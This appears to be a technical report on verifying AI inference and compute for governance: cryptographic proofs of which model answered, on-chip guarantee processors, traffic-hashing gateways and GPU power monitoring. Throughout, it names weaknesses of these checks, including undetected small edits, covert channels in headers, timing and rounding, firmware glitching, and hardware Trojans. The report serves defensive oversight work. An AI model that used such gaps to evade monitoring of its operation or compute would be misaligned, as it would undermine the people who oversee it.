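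The verifier still can't read all the numbers in those equations, because there are billions of them and they would reveal the weights. So before committing to the numbers, the operator encodes them so that even one false number changes nearly all of the encoding. A common code treats 3 and 5 as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, and continues the line to get 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13. If the operator changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, which differs everywhere except at position 1. For longer lists, the code uses curves. The verifier then needs to check only a few random positions, using Merkle inclusion proofs to confirm that the values there belong to the data the operator committed to.

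*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) calls this type of procedure an interactive oracle proof. It is "interactive" because the verifier asks random questions, which would normally require an exchange with the operator. FlashProve avoids the exchange by deriving each question from a hash of everything the operator has committed to so far. If the operator changes a number to suit a question, the hash changes, and so does the question. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

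Opened positions could still leak the weights, so the operator mixes in random numbers. For example, it could make a secret the height of a straight line at position 0 and choose the slope at random. A verifier who saw only the height at position 3 would learn nothing about the secret, because every possible secret is consistent with that height for some slope. With a second height, the verifier could work out the secret. A similar limit probably explains why one FlashProve commitment covers only about 16 million requests, after which the operator has to make a new one.

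The method relies on hash functions, which a large quantum computer is not expected to break. Such a computer would be able to break many of the signatures in use today, which matters for records that people may want to check decades later.

### The test on a 400-billion-parameter model

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available mixture-of-experts model from Meta. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. The proof covers both the selection of sub-networks and the sub-networks that ran, without revealing which ones they were. About 232 GB of weights stay in the computer's ordinary memory and pass through a single H100 GPU in segments.

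The figures in the table come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of the technical report.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights, once | about 39 minutes |
| Customer's one-time download | about 6.5 MB |
| Proof of one 1,024-token request on its own | about 58 seconds |
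| Proofs of 24 such requests in a batch | about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens per second |
| Size of each proof | about 19 MB |
| Checking a proof | about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |

The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. According to 孙, each proof in the main test verified only the first output token. In a further test, the proofs covered every token of the reply, and the proving time did not measurably change. This makes sense because the prover has to process all 1,024 tokens either way. That test reached about 39 reply tokens per second, which implies about 360 reply tokens per request.

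An earlier open-source system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove about 1,000 tokens of the same model. Its proof filled 93.6 GB and took another 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much slower than an H100, so only part of FlashProve's improvement comes from better methods.

Proving still takes far more GPU time than inference. Anthropic compared FlashProve with the serving program vLLM, which ran the same model on eight H100s. Per request, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. 孙 and *FlashProve-Next* both specify that the comparison is with prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, instead presents it as a comparison with running the model normally. Because a model reads tokens several times faster than it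 writes them, the multiple for a whole request with 360 reply tokens would be closer to 30 or 40.

Few operators would spend that much compute on proving every answer. They could instead prove a random sample from a committed log, like the sample of records for re-execution in the previous section. A single H100 could prove 3,200 requests of this size in about eight hours. The proofs would fill about 60 GB, and a 24-thread computer could check them in under an hour if it had enough memory to check one proof per thread. The verifier never needs the weights. Even a small company could afford this.

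### Answers that FlashProve can't prove yet

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, for the prompt and answer combined. That might be enough for the clinic's question about a new drug, but not for a long patient file or an AI agent that works for hours. Systems that can handle longer text may be available soon. The start-up Attestable announced a competing system in August 2026 with a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, though Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

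FlashProve's tests also used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token. A proof could cover random sampling too if the operator committed to the seed.

A harder problem is that FlashProve works with whole numbers, while GPUs normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Anthropic converted publicly available 4-bit weights into an integer model. If the clinic's provider serves the ordinary version, the two versions may produce different tokens when two candidates are almost tied. No valid proof would then exist for the provider's answer, even though the provider did nothing wrong.

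*FlashProve-Next* points out that such failures also leak information. Whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden activations, so someone who sends enough requests and notes which ones fail can learn something about those activations. A provider could avoid both problems by serving the integer model itself, but would then have to give up widely used serving software optimised for floating-point numbers.

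The customer also needs the exact input to check a FlashProve proof. If the provider adds a secret system prompt, it has to disclose that prompt or extend the proof to cover hidden text.

FlashProve produces the proof after the customer has received the answer, so the customer doesn't have to wait for the proof. The delay doesn't matter in a dispute months later, but it matters if a hacker has taken over the server, because the customer may act on a malicious answer before learning that it has no proof. A later check also can't recover stolen data that the hacker has hidden in the answer.

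### What the formal verification covers

Someone who checks a proof needs to know that FlashProve's verifier rejects false ones. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build the system. Constantin reports that Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean proofs establish that FlashProve's honest proofs pass, false ones fail except with negligible probability, and neither kind reveals the weights.

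FlashProve includes two programs for checking proofs, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. The computer-checked argument applies directly to the Lean program and shows that it accepts only statements that the security theorem covers. The two programs agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the fast one is correct but doesn't rule out a disagreement on an unusual file made by an attacker. A court or inspector could use the Lean program to check the few answers that matter most.

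FlashProve exists as a description in a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and according to Pogorelec the team doesn't promise that all three match. Someone also has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express what a customer wants to know. For example, if a statement had left out the check that the model chose the right sub-networks, Lean would still have accepted the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that AI-written formal proofs in general have this limit, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have no commercial reason to play down its value.

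The program that generates FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified. That is a small risk for customers, since the checking program should reject a false proof no matter how the operator made it. The risk is greater for the operator, because a bug that made the random masking predictable could let valid proofs gradually reveal the weights.

### DeepProve and cheaper schemes

DeepProve is another open-source system for proving a language model's whole inference, including every token it generates. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, it draws on the earlier designs zkLLM, which can prove correct execution while protecting the model's parameters, and zkGPT, which simplifies the equations to speed up proving. The survey describes systems like DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary high-volume serving. FlashProve's cost five months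 later supports that judgement, although its test used a very large model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that checks only part of the computation. The operator records the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals those along a few random paths through the model so that the verifier can check those steps. This cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds on Llama-2-7B and a small image model. An operator that used a different model throughout would probably be caught, because almost all of its values would be wrong. One that altered only a few values near the end would be more likely to escape detection, which is a serious weakness when a dispute depends on a single word.

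*FlashProve-Next* also checks random samples, but inside a zero-knowledge proof. Despite the name, it comes from an independent researcher, not Anthropic. It addresses FlashProve's rounding problem by letting the provider serve the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation, and the proof shows that the sampled blocks are correct within a published tolerance for rounding. In calibration tests on five models, all of the roughly 3.8 million honest results fell within the tolerance.

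FlashProve's default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation is bad, so a provider could skip just under half of it on every answer and still pass. If half is bad, each random sample has a 50% chance of missing it, and the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The odds need to be this low because a provider can discard a failing proof and try again with slightly different data, which produces new random samples. The design allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which would give the provider about a 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of passing. It uses three separate groups of 105 samples, 315 in total. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, or about 6.6 times the work.

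A provider that sends a request to a cheaper model would still exceed the high threshold, because nearly all the computation for that answer would be wrong. If the provider ran the real model and then changed one word, the error would be well below the threshold, and *FlashProve-Next* explicitly excludes such small changes from its guarantee.

The prototype isn't faster in practice yet. It took 450 seconds to prove an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, under a weaker setting with 153 samples, while FlashProve took 58 seconds for a request to Maverick. The tests used different GPUs, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The argument that the prototype's faster version hides the weights is also incomplete.

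Some services already use cryptography to keep the customer's prompt secret from the machines that process it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes using the same cryptography for verification. One of its two protocols was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method of the time for one pass through Llama-2-7B. The protocol resists many kinds of attack but gives weaker guarantees than a zero-knowledge proof. The speedup also applies only if the service already uses the privacy mechanism, and few large services do.

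### What a proof replaces

A customer who checks a FlashProve proof doesn't have to trust a chip maker, a cloud company or an attestation key. Even if an attacker extracts every key from the operator's servers, as in the TEE.fail attack, old and new proofs are as reliable as before. This would matter most to a treaty inspector from a country that distrusts NVIDIA and Intel. The inspector could write a new checking program from the published protocol and run it on a computer bought in their own country.

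With FlashProve, the customer depends on the hash function, the security argument and the checking program. Outsiders can examine all three, but they can't examine a GPU's firmware. However, unlike a TEE, FlashProve can't keep the customer's prompt secret from the operator, who needs it to produce the proof.

The proof has no signature, so it doesn't show who ran the model. Maverick's weights are public, so the clinic could download them, commit to them and prove an answer that the provider never gave. With a closed model, only someone who holds the weights could do this. The clinic still needs a signed receipt to show that the provider sent the answer, while the proof shows that the committed model produces it.

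The proof also doesn't show when the model ran. With greedy decoding, it establishes that certain weights produce a given output from a given input, which is true at any time. An operator could answer without running the model and compute a valid proof months later, provided the answer was the one the model would have given. The customer would have lost nothing, but an investigator who needs to know when an inference took place would still need a nonce or an entry in an outside log.

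Someone also has to connect the commitment to a model's name, because a provider could commit to last year's weights while advertising this year's model. FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, so the customer would notice a much smaller model but not an older one of the same design. An auditor could solve this by testing the model under the same commitment, though a matching commitment would be no better than a matching hash as evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

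Proofs also can't reveal inferences that the operator doesn't disclose. Anthropic suggests that regulators could ask a company for proofs of its inference over a certain period, to support a rule that its chips must serve existing models and not train stronger ones. 孙 notes that these proofs would show that the inference took place but could not rule out training alongside it.

Anthropic also makes a suggestion that is easier to satisfy, which is that before releasing software, a developer could prove that a certain model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it and found none. At 39 reply tokens per second, one H100 could prove that much output in about seven hours. But with a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, the model could look at only a short piece of code at a time. The developer could also leave out any run that found a flaw.

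### Chips built for proving

A faster prover would make proofs practical for more than a small sample. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, estimates that generating a zkSNARK takes roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as running the program itself. FlashProve's multiple is 72 to 94, on a general-purpose GPU. Better algorithms have therefore already delivered much of the speedup that people might have expected from new chips.

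Larger batches won't raise throughput much further, so any large gain has to come from better algorithms or faster hardware. FlashProve's times fit a pattern of about 51 seconds per batch plus about 7 seconds per request. If that pattern holds, throughput can't exceed about 143 tokens per second, however large the batch. A batch of 24 reached 110 tokens per second and a batch of 64 reached 123, though Razzaq reports that the larger size is unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, according to Anthropic's guide.

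A special chip could plausibly speed up the remaining work, which includes a lot of hashing and exact whole-number arithmetic, because AI chips devote most of their area to low-precision multiplication. Dedicated chips displaced GPUs in Bitcoin mining within a few years, but mining relies on a single hash function. Proving inference also requires storing and moving enormous amounts of data, and researchers still change the algorithms often, so Bitcoin is weak evidence of what a special chip could achieve here. A chip ten times as cost-effective as an H100 would still leave proving seven to nine times as expensive as prefill. To match the cost of prefill, the chip would have to be about 72 times as cost-effective as an H100.

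Customers would not need to trust the maker of such a chip, because even if the chip were faulty or its maker dishonest, false proofs would still fail the check on the customer's own computer. Only the operator would need to trust the maker, because a malicious chip could leak the weights it handles.

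## The guarantee processor: proposals to build monitoring into AI hardware

Receipts and proofs cover only the inferences that an operator discloses. One proposed remedy is to build the monitor into the hardware, so that all work must pass through it to reach the AI chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes a design called flexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would read the data and instructions that pass between the AI chip and the outside world, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about the AI chip's work.

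The guarantee processor could also block work that breaks a rule, for example by refusing to run a model whose hash is not on an approved list. A firmware update could change the rules, but only with enough signatures. If five states shared control and an update needed three signatures, no two states could change the rules alone. Rules can only cover what the computation reveals. Petrie and colleagues note that a model searching a program for security flaws does the same work whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

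### What the processor would see during an inference

A companion report, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, lists five sources of evidence: the AI chip's memory, its instructions, its network traffic, its built-in performance counters and its power use. For the clinic's question about a new drug, a guarantee processor on the main data path could record the following:

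1. The operator loads the model, and the processor hashes the weights as they pass. An AIR receipt identifies the model's files, but this hash would cover the numbers that reached the chip, after any compression on the host computer.
2. The question arrives as a list of tokens. The processor hashes them and notes the time from its own clock.
3. The host computer sends kernels, the small programs that tell the chip what to calculate. The processor logs them.
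4. If several chips share the model, activations travel between them. Each chip's guarantee processor can record what it sent and received.
5. The answer's tokens leave the chip, and the processor hashes those too. If the operator's software later changed "No" to "Yes", the clinic's copy would not match the log.

The main difficulty is that only software can identify which numbers belong to the clinic's request. Petrie and Aarne suggest that software declare each operation and that the guarantee processor check the declarations by recalculating random parts of the results. They would like the guarantee processor to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU.

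With that much power, it could recheck about one block of results in 192. An operator that falsified 1,000 blocks would have a 99.5% chance of being caught, but one that falsified a single block would have a 0.5% chance.

The processor's workload also depends on its position. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its memory, 900 GB with neighbouring GPUs and 128 GB with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these streams would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the GPU's own. A processor between the GPU and the rest of the server would therefore need the least computing power, but it could also monitor the least of the GPU's activity.

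### From training snapshots to inference logs

On-chip logging began as a way to monitor training. In 2023 Shavit proposed that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights and store its hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a plan in which inspectors would collect logs from a sample of chips and check whether the declared training run explained the snapshots. Training changes the weights step by step, so an inspector can repeat the steps between two snapshots and compare the result with the second.

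Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so every snapshot of a server that runs only its declared model should show the same model hash. This makes an undeclared model easier to spot. A few hundred snapshots at unpredictable moments would very probably detect a chip that ran an undeclared model 1% of the time. But a snapshot captures only the requests in memory at that instant, so the processor has to log prompts and outputs as they pass through it to record every answer.

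### The size of the log and its route to a verifier

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an AI chip processes 10 kernels per second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. For 100,000 chips, that adds up to 1 GB of descriptions per second. The estimate is for AI workloads in general and looks far too low for inference. In Asad and Grunseid's speed test, vLLM sent the GPU about 41,000 pieces of work per second.

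| What the processor logs | Data per chip per day |
|---|---|
| Every kernel, at Petrie and Aarne's rate | about 0.9 GB |
| Every kernel, at vLLM's rate | about 3.6 TB |
| One kilobyte per answer | about 0.35 GB |

The last row assumes 500-token answers generated at 2,000 tokens per second, the speed that Cankaya and colleagues assume for one GPU. A year of these records would fit on an ordinary solid-state drive. The chip runs nearly the same sequence of kernels for every token, so the processor could shrink the kernel log too by storing the sequence once and counting repetitions.

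The log has to survive a power cut, and only the guarantee processor should be able to change it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests putting standard flash memory inside a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, because attackers can cause errors by disturbing the power. The processor could also keep just the newest hash of a hash chain in this protected memory and leave the full log on an ordinary disk.

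A signed entry can travel to the verifier over the operator's network, but the operator could withhold it. Petrie and Aarne describe a possible solution in which the chip needs a fresh licence at regular intervals, and auditors issue one only after receiving evidence about the chip's recent work. An operator that withheld its log would then lose the use of the chip.

This would give much better evidence of completeness than the monotonic counters described earlier, because a guarantee processor on a chip's only data path would monitor all the work that reaches the chip, whatever software the operator ran. It would provide no evidence about chips without a guarantee processor, and Petrie and colleagues expect that determined actors will always have access to some of those.

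Operators may not want to hand over detailed logs, which could reveal how their systems work. The logs could stay on the device until an incident, as they do in an aircraft's flight recorder, or go to the regulator after a delay. The guarantee processor could also check whether a rule was followed and send only a signed result, such as "every answer this month came from an audited model". The verifier would then have to trust the program that did the check.

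The verifier needs the processor's public key to check any of these signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing publish its own list of keys, so that others can compare the lists.

### What operators could use sooner

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading AI chips. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider several options that use existing hardware.

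**Logs from a TEE** need the least new work. Software in a TEE signs a log of the programs and data it loads, much as it signs receipts. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on such logs for training. An operator can avoid the logging by running other software, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that the logs would withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access.

A firmware update could turn a processor already on the AI chip into a monitor. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which form a management processor with access to everything in the GPU. Only the manufacturer can sign new firmware for this processor, and outsiders would have trouble checking how the processor behaves because the chip is closed. An attacker might also get the chip to accept false firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the signature.

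Petrie and Aarne favour **a replacement network card** for an outside project. The card connects a server to the rest of the data centre, and Amazon already fits its own cards to NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. But if all the GPUs that run a model are in one server, only the prompt and the answer might pass through the card. It could collect more data by reading the GPUs' memory directly. However, when Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode blocked other companies' devices from reading that memory, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify the reads. NVIDIA would have to change that mode before an operator could fully use both it and the card.

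The module that administrators use to manage a server would be easier to replace, but it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes placing a small chip much closer to the computation, beneath the stacks of memory inside an AI accelerator. The chip would monitor memory traffic directly, and an attacker would have trouble reaching it. Several makers' accelerators use the same memory standard, so one design could fit many of them, though it would still require new hardware.

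Petrie and Aarne estimate that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working flexHEG system. If the system proved easy to add to existing machines, deployment could follow in two to four years.

### Counting operations

Some proposals would only count how much work a chip does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three architectures for this kind of on-chip metering, one of which is the guarantee processor:

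| Architecture | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated circuits | Thousands of small blocks each reduce a usage allowance and stop part of the chip when it runs out | The blocks are spread across the chip, with no single protective enclosure | Requires research and development |
| Guarantee processor | One auxiliary processor in an enclosure monitors all instructions and data | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed | Requires research and development |
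| Repurposed counters | Existing counters of operations, memory use and traffic report to a regulator | Designed for debugging, and accessible through firmware | No separate rating; metering as a whole requires research and development |

In this taxonomy, "requires research and development" means that an idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The taxonomy recommends repurposed counters for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. It ranks the counters as the weakest of the three against a dishonest operator.

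*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), also by Petrie, proposes building the dedicated circuits into a chip as many separate blocks. An attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. The blocks are meant to control how much a chip can be used and would not record individual answers.

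A reliable count of operations could still help to check a receipt. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 500-token answer takes about 70 trillion operations with a 70-billion-parameter model and 8 trillion with an 8-billion-parameter one. If an operator's receipts named the large model but its chips had done only a ninth of the expected work, the receipts would be false. The operator could add useless calculations to hide this, but that would cancel the saving from using the smaller model. The count wouldn't distinguish two models of the same size, or reveal that the operator had compressed the weights.

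### Enclosures and early prototypes

An attacker who opened the enclosure unnoticed could copy the signing key or feed the guarantee processor false data. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking past work, since seals and cameras would make it hard to interfere with many machines undetected. Enforcing rules on future work requires an enclosure that responds to tampering immediately. It could contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical resistance changes when somebody cuts it. The device would then wipe its keys and, if the rules required it, permanently disable the AI chip.

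Another design derives the secret key from physical properties of the enclosure's wall, so damage to the wall destroys the key. It needs no battery, but it may take seconds to react, and some attacks are faster.

The enclosure also contains the memory, so an attacker would have to get through the wall before tapping the memory connection the way the TEE.fail attack did. Each device could also send a frequent "all OK" signal. If the signals stopped on 10 June, an auditor would have a likely date for the break-in, which was missing from the earlier example of a leaked key.

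IBM and Private Machines already sell enclosed security devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of these devices. AI chips are harder to enclose because each can give off up to 1,200 watts, and air or liquid has to carry that heat through the enclosure's wall without leaving a way in for tools. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but one breach would expose many chips, and a technician couldn't replace a faulty part without opening the enclosure.

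Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though at an unknown cost per device. According to a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, an attacker with enough time to image or modify a chip can extract secrets from it, even while it is running.

Some of the parts are under development. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. These measurements can help identify the type of work the chip is doing, but they don't contain the prompt or the answer. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. Its recruitment notice, posted by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong, says the product prevents modifications at the scale of nanometres, but a job advertisement is weak evidence that it does.

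### Who checks the guarantee processor

If NVIDIA designed the guarantee processor and a single factory made it, an inspector who distrusts either company would have little reason to believe its log. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the main risk of hardware Trojans (hidden malicious circuits) in the early stages of design and manufacturing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that an inspector has to establish that the design has no backdoor and that the finished chip matches it. The inspector also needs to know who generated the secret keys and who can sign firmware updates.

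*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available checks and finds that none is sufficient by itself. Cankaya and colleagues cite three attacks from that study, none of which a software update can repair after delivery. A supplier could hide malicious circuits in a ready-made block that the chip's designer buys. A factory could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which is hard to see under a microscope. Somebody could also swap in a different piece of silicon when the chip is packaged.

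Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. The guarantee processor is a good candidate for the strictest checks because the whole log depends on it and it is much smaller than an AI chip.

To guard against backdoors in the design, Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust that experts from rival countries could examine line by line. A factory could still make a chip that differs from the published design.

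**Inspection of samples** tests whether the factory followed the plans. Inspectors pick finished chips at random, take them apart layer by layer and compare them with the published design. If 1% of the chips had a Trojan, a few hundred samples would probably include one. If only one chip in 10,000 did, 300 samples would have a 3% chance of including one. An operator that needed only a small secret cluster could accept that risk, and inspectors could also fail to recognise a Trojan in a chip they examined.

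*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, considers testing the inspectors by giving them deliberately modified chips. The notes leave open what should happen if an inspector misses a modified chip or reports a Trojan in one that is supposed to be clean. They suggest doing the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts, and mention X-ray and infrared methods that might avoid destroying the chips.

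Several manufacturers could each supply a guarantee processor for the same machine. Petrie and Aarne propose running the same instructions on three of them and following the majority. If each had an independent 10% chance of a backdoor, the chance that at least two had one would be 2.8%. Requiring all three to agree would cut the chance of a false statement to 0.1%, but then any one of them could stop the machine.

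**Verifiable ASICs** reduce the amount of advanced hardware that anyone has to trust. An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular job. "Verifiable ASICs", a 2016 paper by Wahby and colleagues, considers a buyer who trusts only an old-fashioned factory, whose chips are slow. A fast chip from an untrusted advanced factory does the work and produces a proof, which a slow chip from the trusted factory checks. For some computations, the pair performed at least as well as the slow chip would have alone.

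Freivalds' check, described in the previous section, shows how this might work for a language model. Suppose the AI chip multiplies a 4,096-by-4,096 grid of weights by a list of 4,096 activations, which takes about 16.8 million multiplications. The trusted chip picks 4,096 random numbers and combines them with the weights once, in advance. It can then check each new result with 8,192 multiplications, about 2,000 times fewer. Because the trusted chip reuses its random numbers, it must keep them secret from the AI chip.

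The trusted chip would also have to allow for rounding and check the steps between the matrix products. Even then, it could verify only that the results it received were correct. To rule out other work on the AI chip, it would have to control every path in and out of that chip, as a guarantee processor does.

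## Network taps and current sensors: records made outside the operator's chips

A chip's log doesn't record work done on undeclared machines, and an operator that has copied the chip's attestation key can forge entries. A verifier who wants evidence the operator can't forge has to collect it outside the chips. The cables leading to the chips are an obvious place to do this, because network cables carry the prompts and answers and power cables carry the current that every computation draws.

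### A gateway that hashes all traffic

In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues described a design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre, but nobody has built one.

Customers' prompts normally arrive encrypted. A server at the edge of the data centre decrypts them and passes them to the internal network. The device would sit just behind that server, where the data are readable, and every link to the outside world would have to run through it or another like it. It would handle each packet of data as follows:

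1. Overwrite the parts of the packet's header that a sender can choose freely, because the operator could hide messages there.
2. Hash the packet's contents, usually together with those of its neighbours, and send the hash to the verifier.
3. Hold the packet briefly and release it on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets can't carry a message either.

The operator stores the full data, and the verifier stores only the hashes and their arrival times. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data.

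Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. One customer gets a 120-token answer, and the next gets a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator has to supply both conversations. If it had deleted either one or changed a single word, it could not reproduce the hash.

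Sending the verifier a hash of every answer that leaves the building would solve much of the problem of missing records, since a receipt exists only if the operator's software writes one. A matching hash doesn't show which model produced the answer, so the verifier would still need the supervised reruns described earlier.

### How each side checks the other

The verifier must trust the processor that computes the hashes, but the operator may fear that this processor also sends out customers' prompts. The cable to the verifier therefore passes through a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre into two copies. The operator reads one copy, computes the same hashes from its own data and confirms that nothing else went out. Optical isolators, which pass light in only one direction, prevent the operator from interfering with the verifier's copy.

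The hash processor could still signal to the verifier by varying the timing of the hashes. A component controlled by the operator prevents this by evening out the timing. The verifier has a second splitter behind that component to check that the operator hasn't changed any hashes.

The new header values have to be random, and neither the operator nor the verifier should be able to choose them. Each commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1010, the result is 1100. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is random.

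Unlike the guarantee-processor design, this arrangement needs no processor that both sides trust.

### What the gateway would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second. They assume the most wasteful case, in which every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting and every packet has its own hash. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data. At early-2026 prices, hard drives for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. With one hash for every 150 packets, the verifier would collect about 1.3 petabytes a year.

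Larger groups also make it harder to guess the tokens behind a hash. With one token per hash, the verifier would need to try only the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or hashes that cover many packets.

They expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time. The German stock exchange has similar equipment, with dozens of network taps that record trades with precise times. A device for a treaty would also need testing by experts who try to defeat it, which the estimate probably doesn't cover.

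### What the gateway leaves open

The gateway provides no direct evidence about work whose results stay inside the building. For example, an operator could train a forbidden model and store it there. Most results are useful only once they leave, but some are very small. The answer to "Will this design work?" is one bit, and Cankaya and colleagues concede that blocking every bit is probably impossible.

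Larger amounts of data could leave inside ordinary answers, because a rerun has to tolerate some rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, this is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues' estimate of more than 200 days, described earlier, was for a smaller flow of answers. Exactly reproducible inference would remove most of this leak, but the operator would have to record details such as which requests the GPU processed together.

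The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. A hidden cable or radio transmitter would bypass it, and researchers have sent data out of isolated computers through power lines and heat. Someone has to guard the building against all of these, a task Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

### Recognising work from a GPU's supply current

A sensor on the power cable can provide evidence about work that never leaves the building. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and detects changes in its current. It took about 200,000 readings per second and recorded 23.4 hours of data.

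In the test, the operator declares that the GPU only serves a model, so it may process prompts, generate answers or sit idle, but not train. Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training and other work, and in one study the detection rate fell to 43% against a disguise the examples didn't include. Kimpson instead used a one-class model, which learns only from recordings of the declared work and flags anything that looks different.

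The software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers that capture the pattern of the current but not its strength. It then splits the windows of declared work into smaller and smaller groups, each time at a random value of one of those numbers. An unusual window ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, which has many close neighbours. The software applies the same splits to each new window, and the fewer it takes to isolate the window, the higher the score. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows in a second set of recordings of declared work exceed. The monitor raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

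The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways. In a continuous test, the monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds. In 47 episodes, an alarm was already on at the start, probably left over from the previous episode.

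The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was busy for only 28 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 28 minutes, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of up to about six per hour. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours would add up to about 270,000 a day across 100,000 GPUs. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, because a large training run occupies many GPUs. Kimpson did not test this approach, since the study used only one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters.

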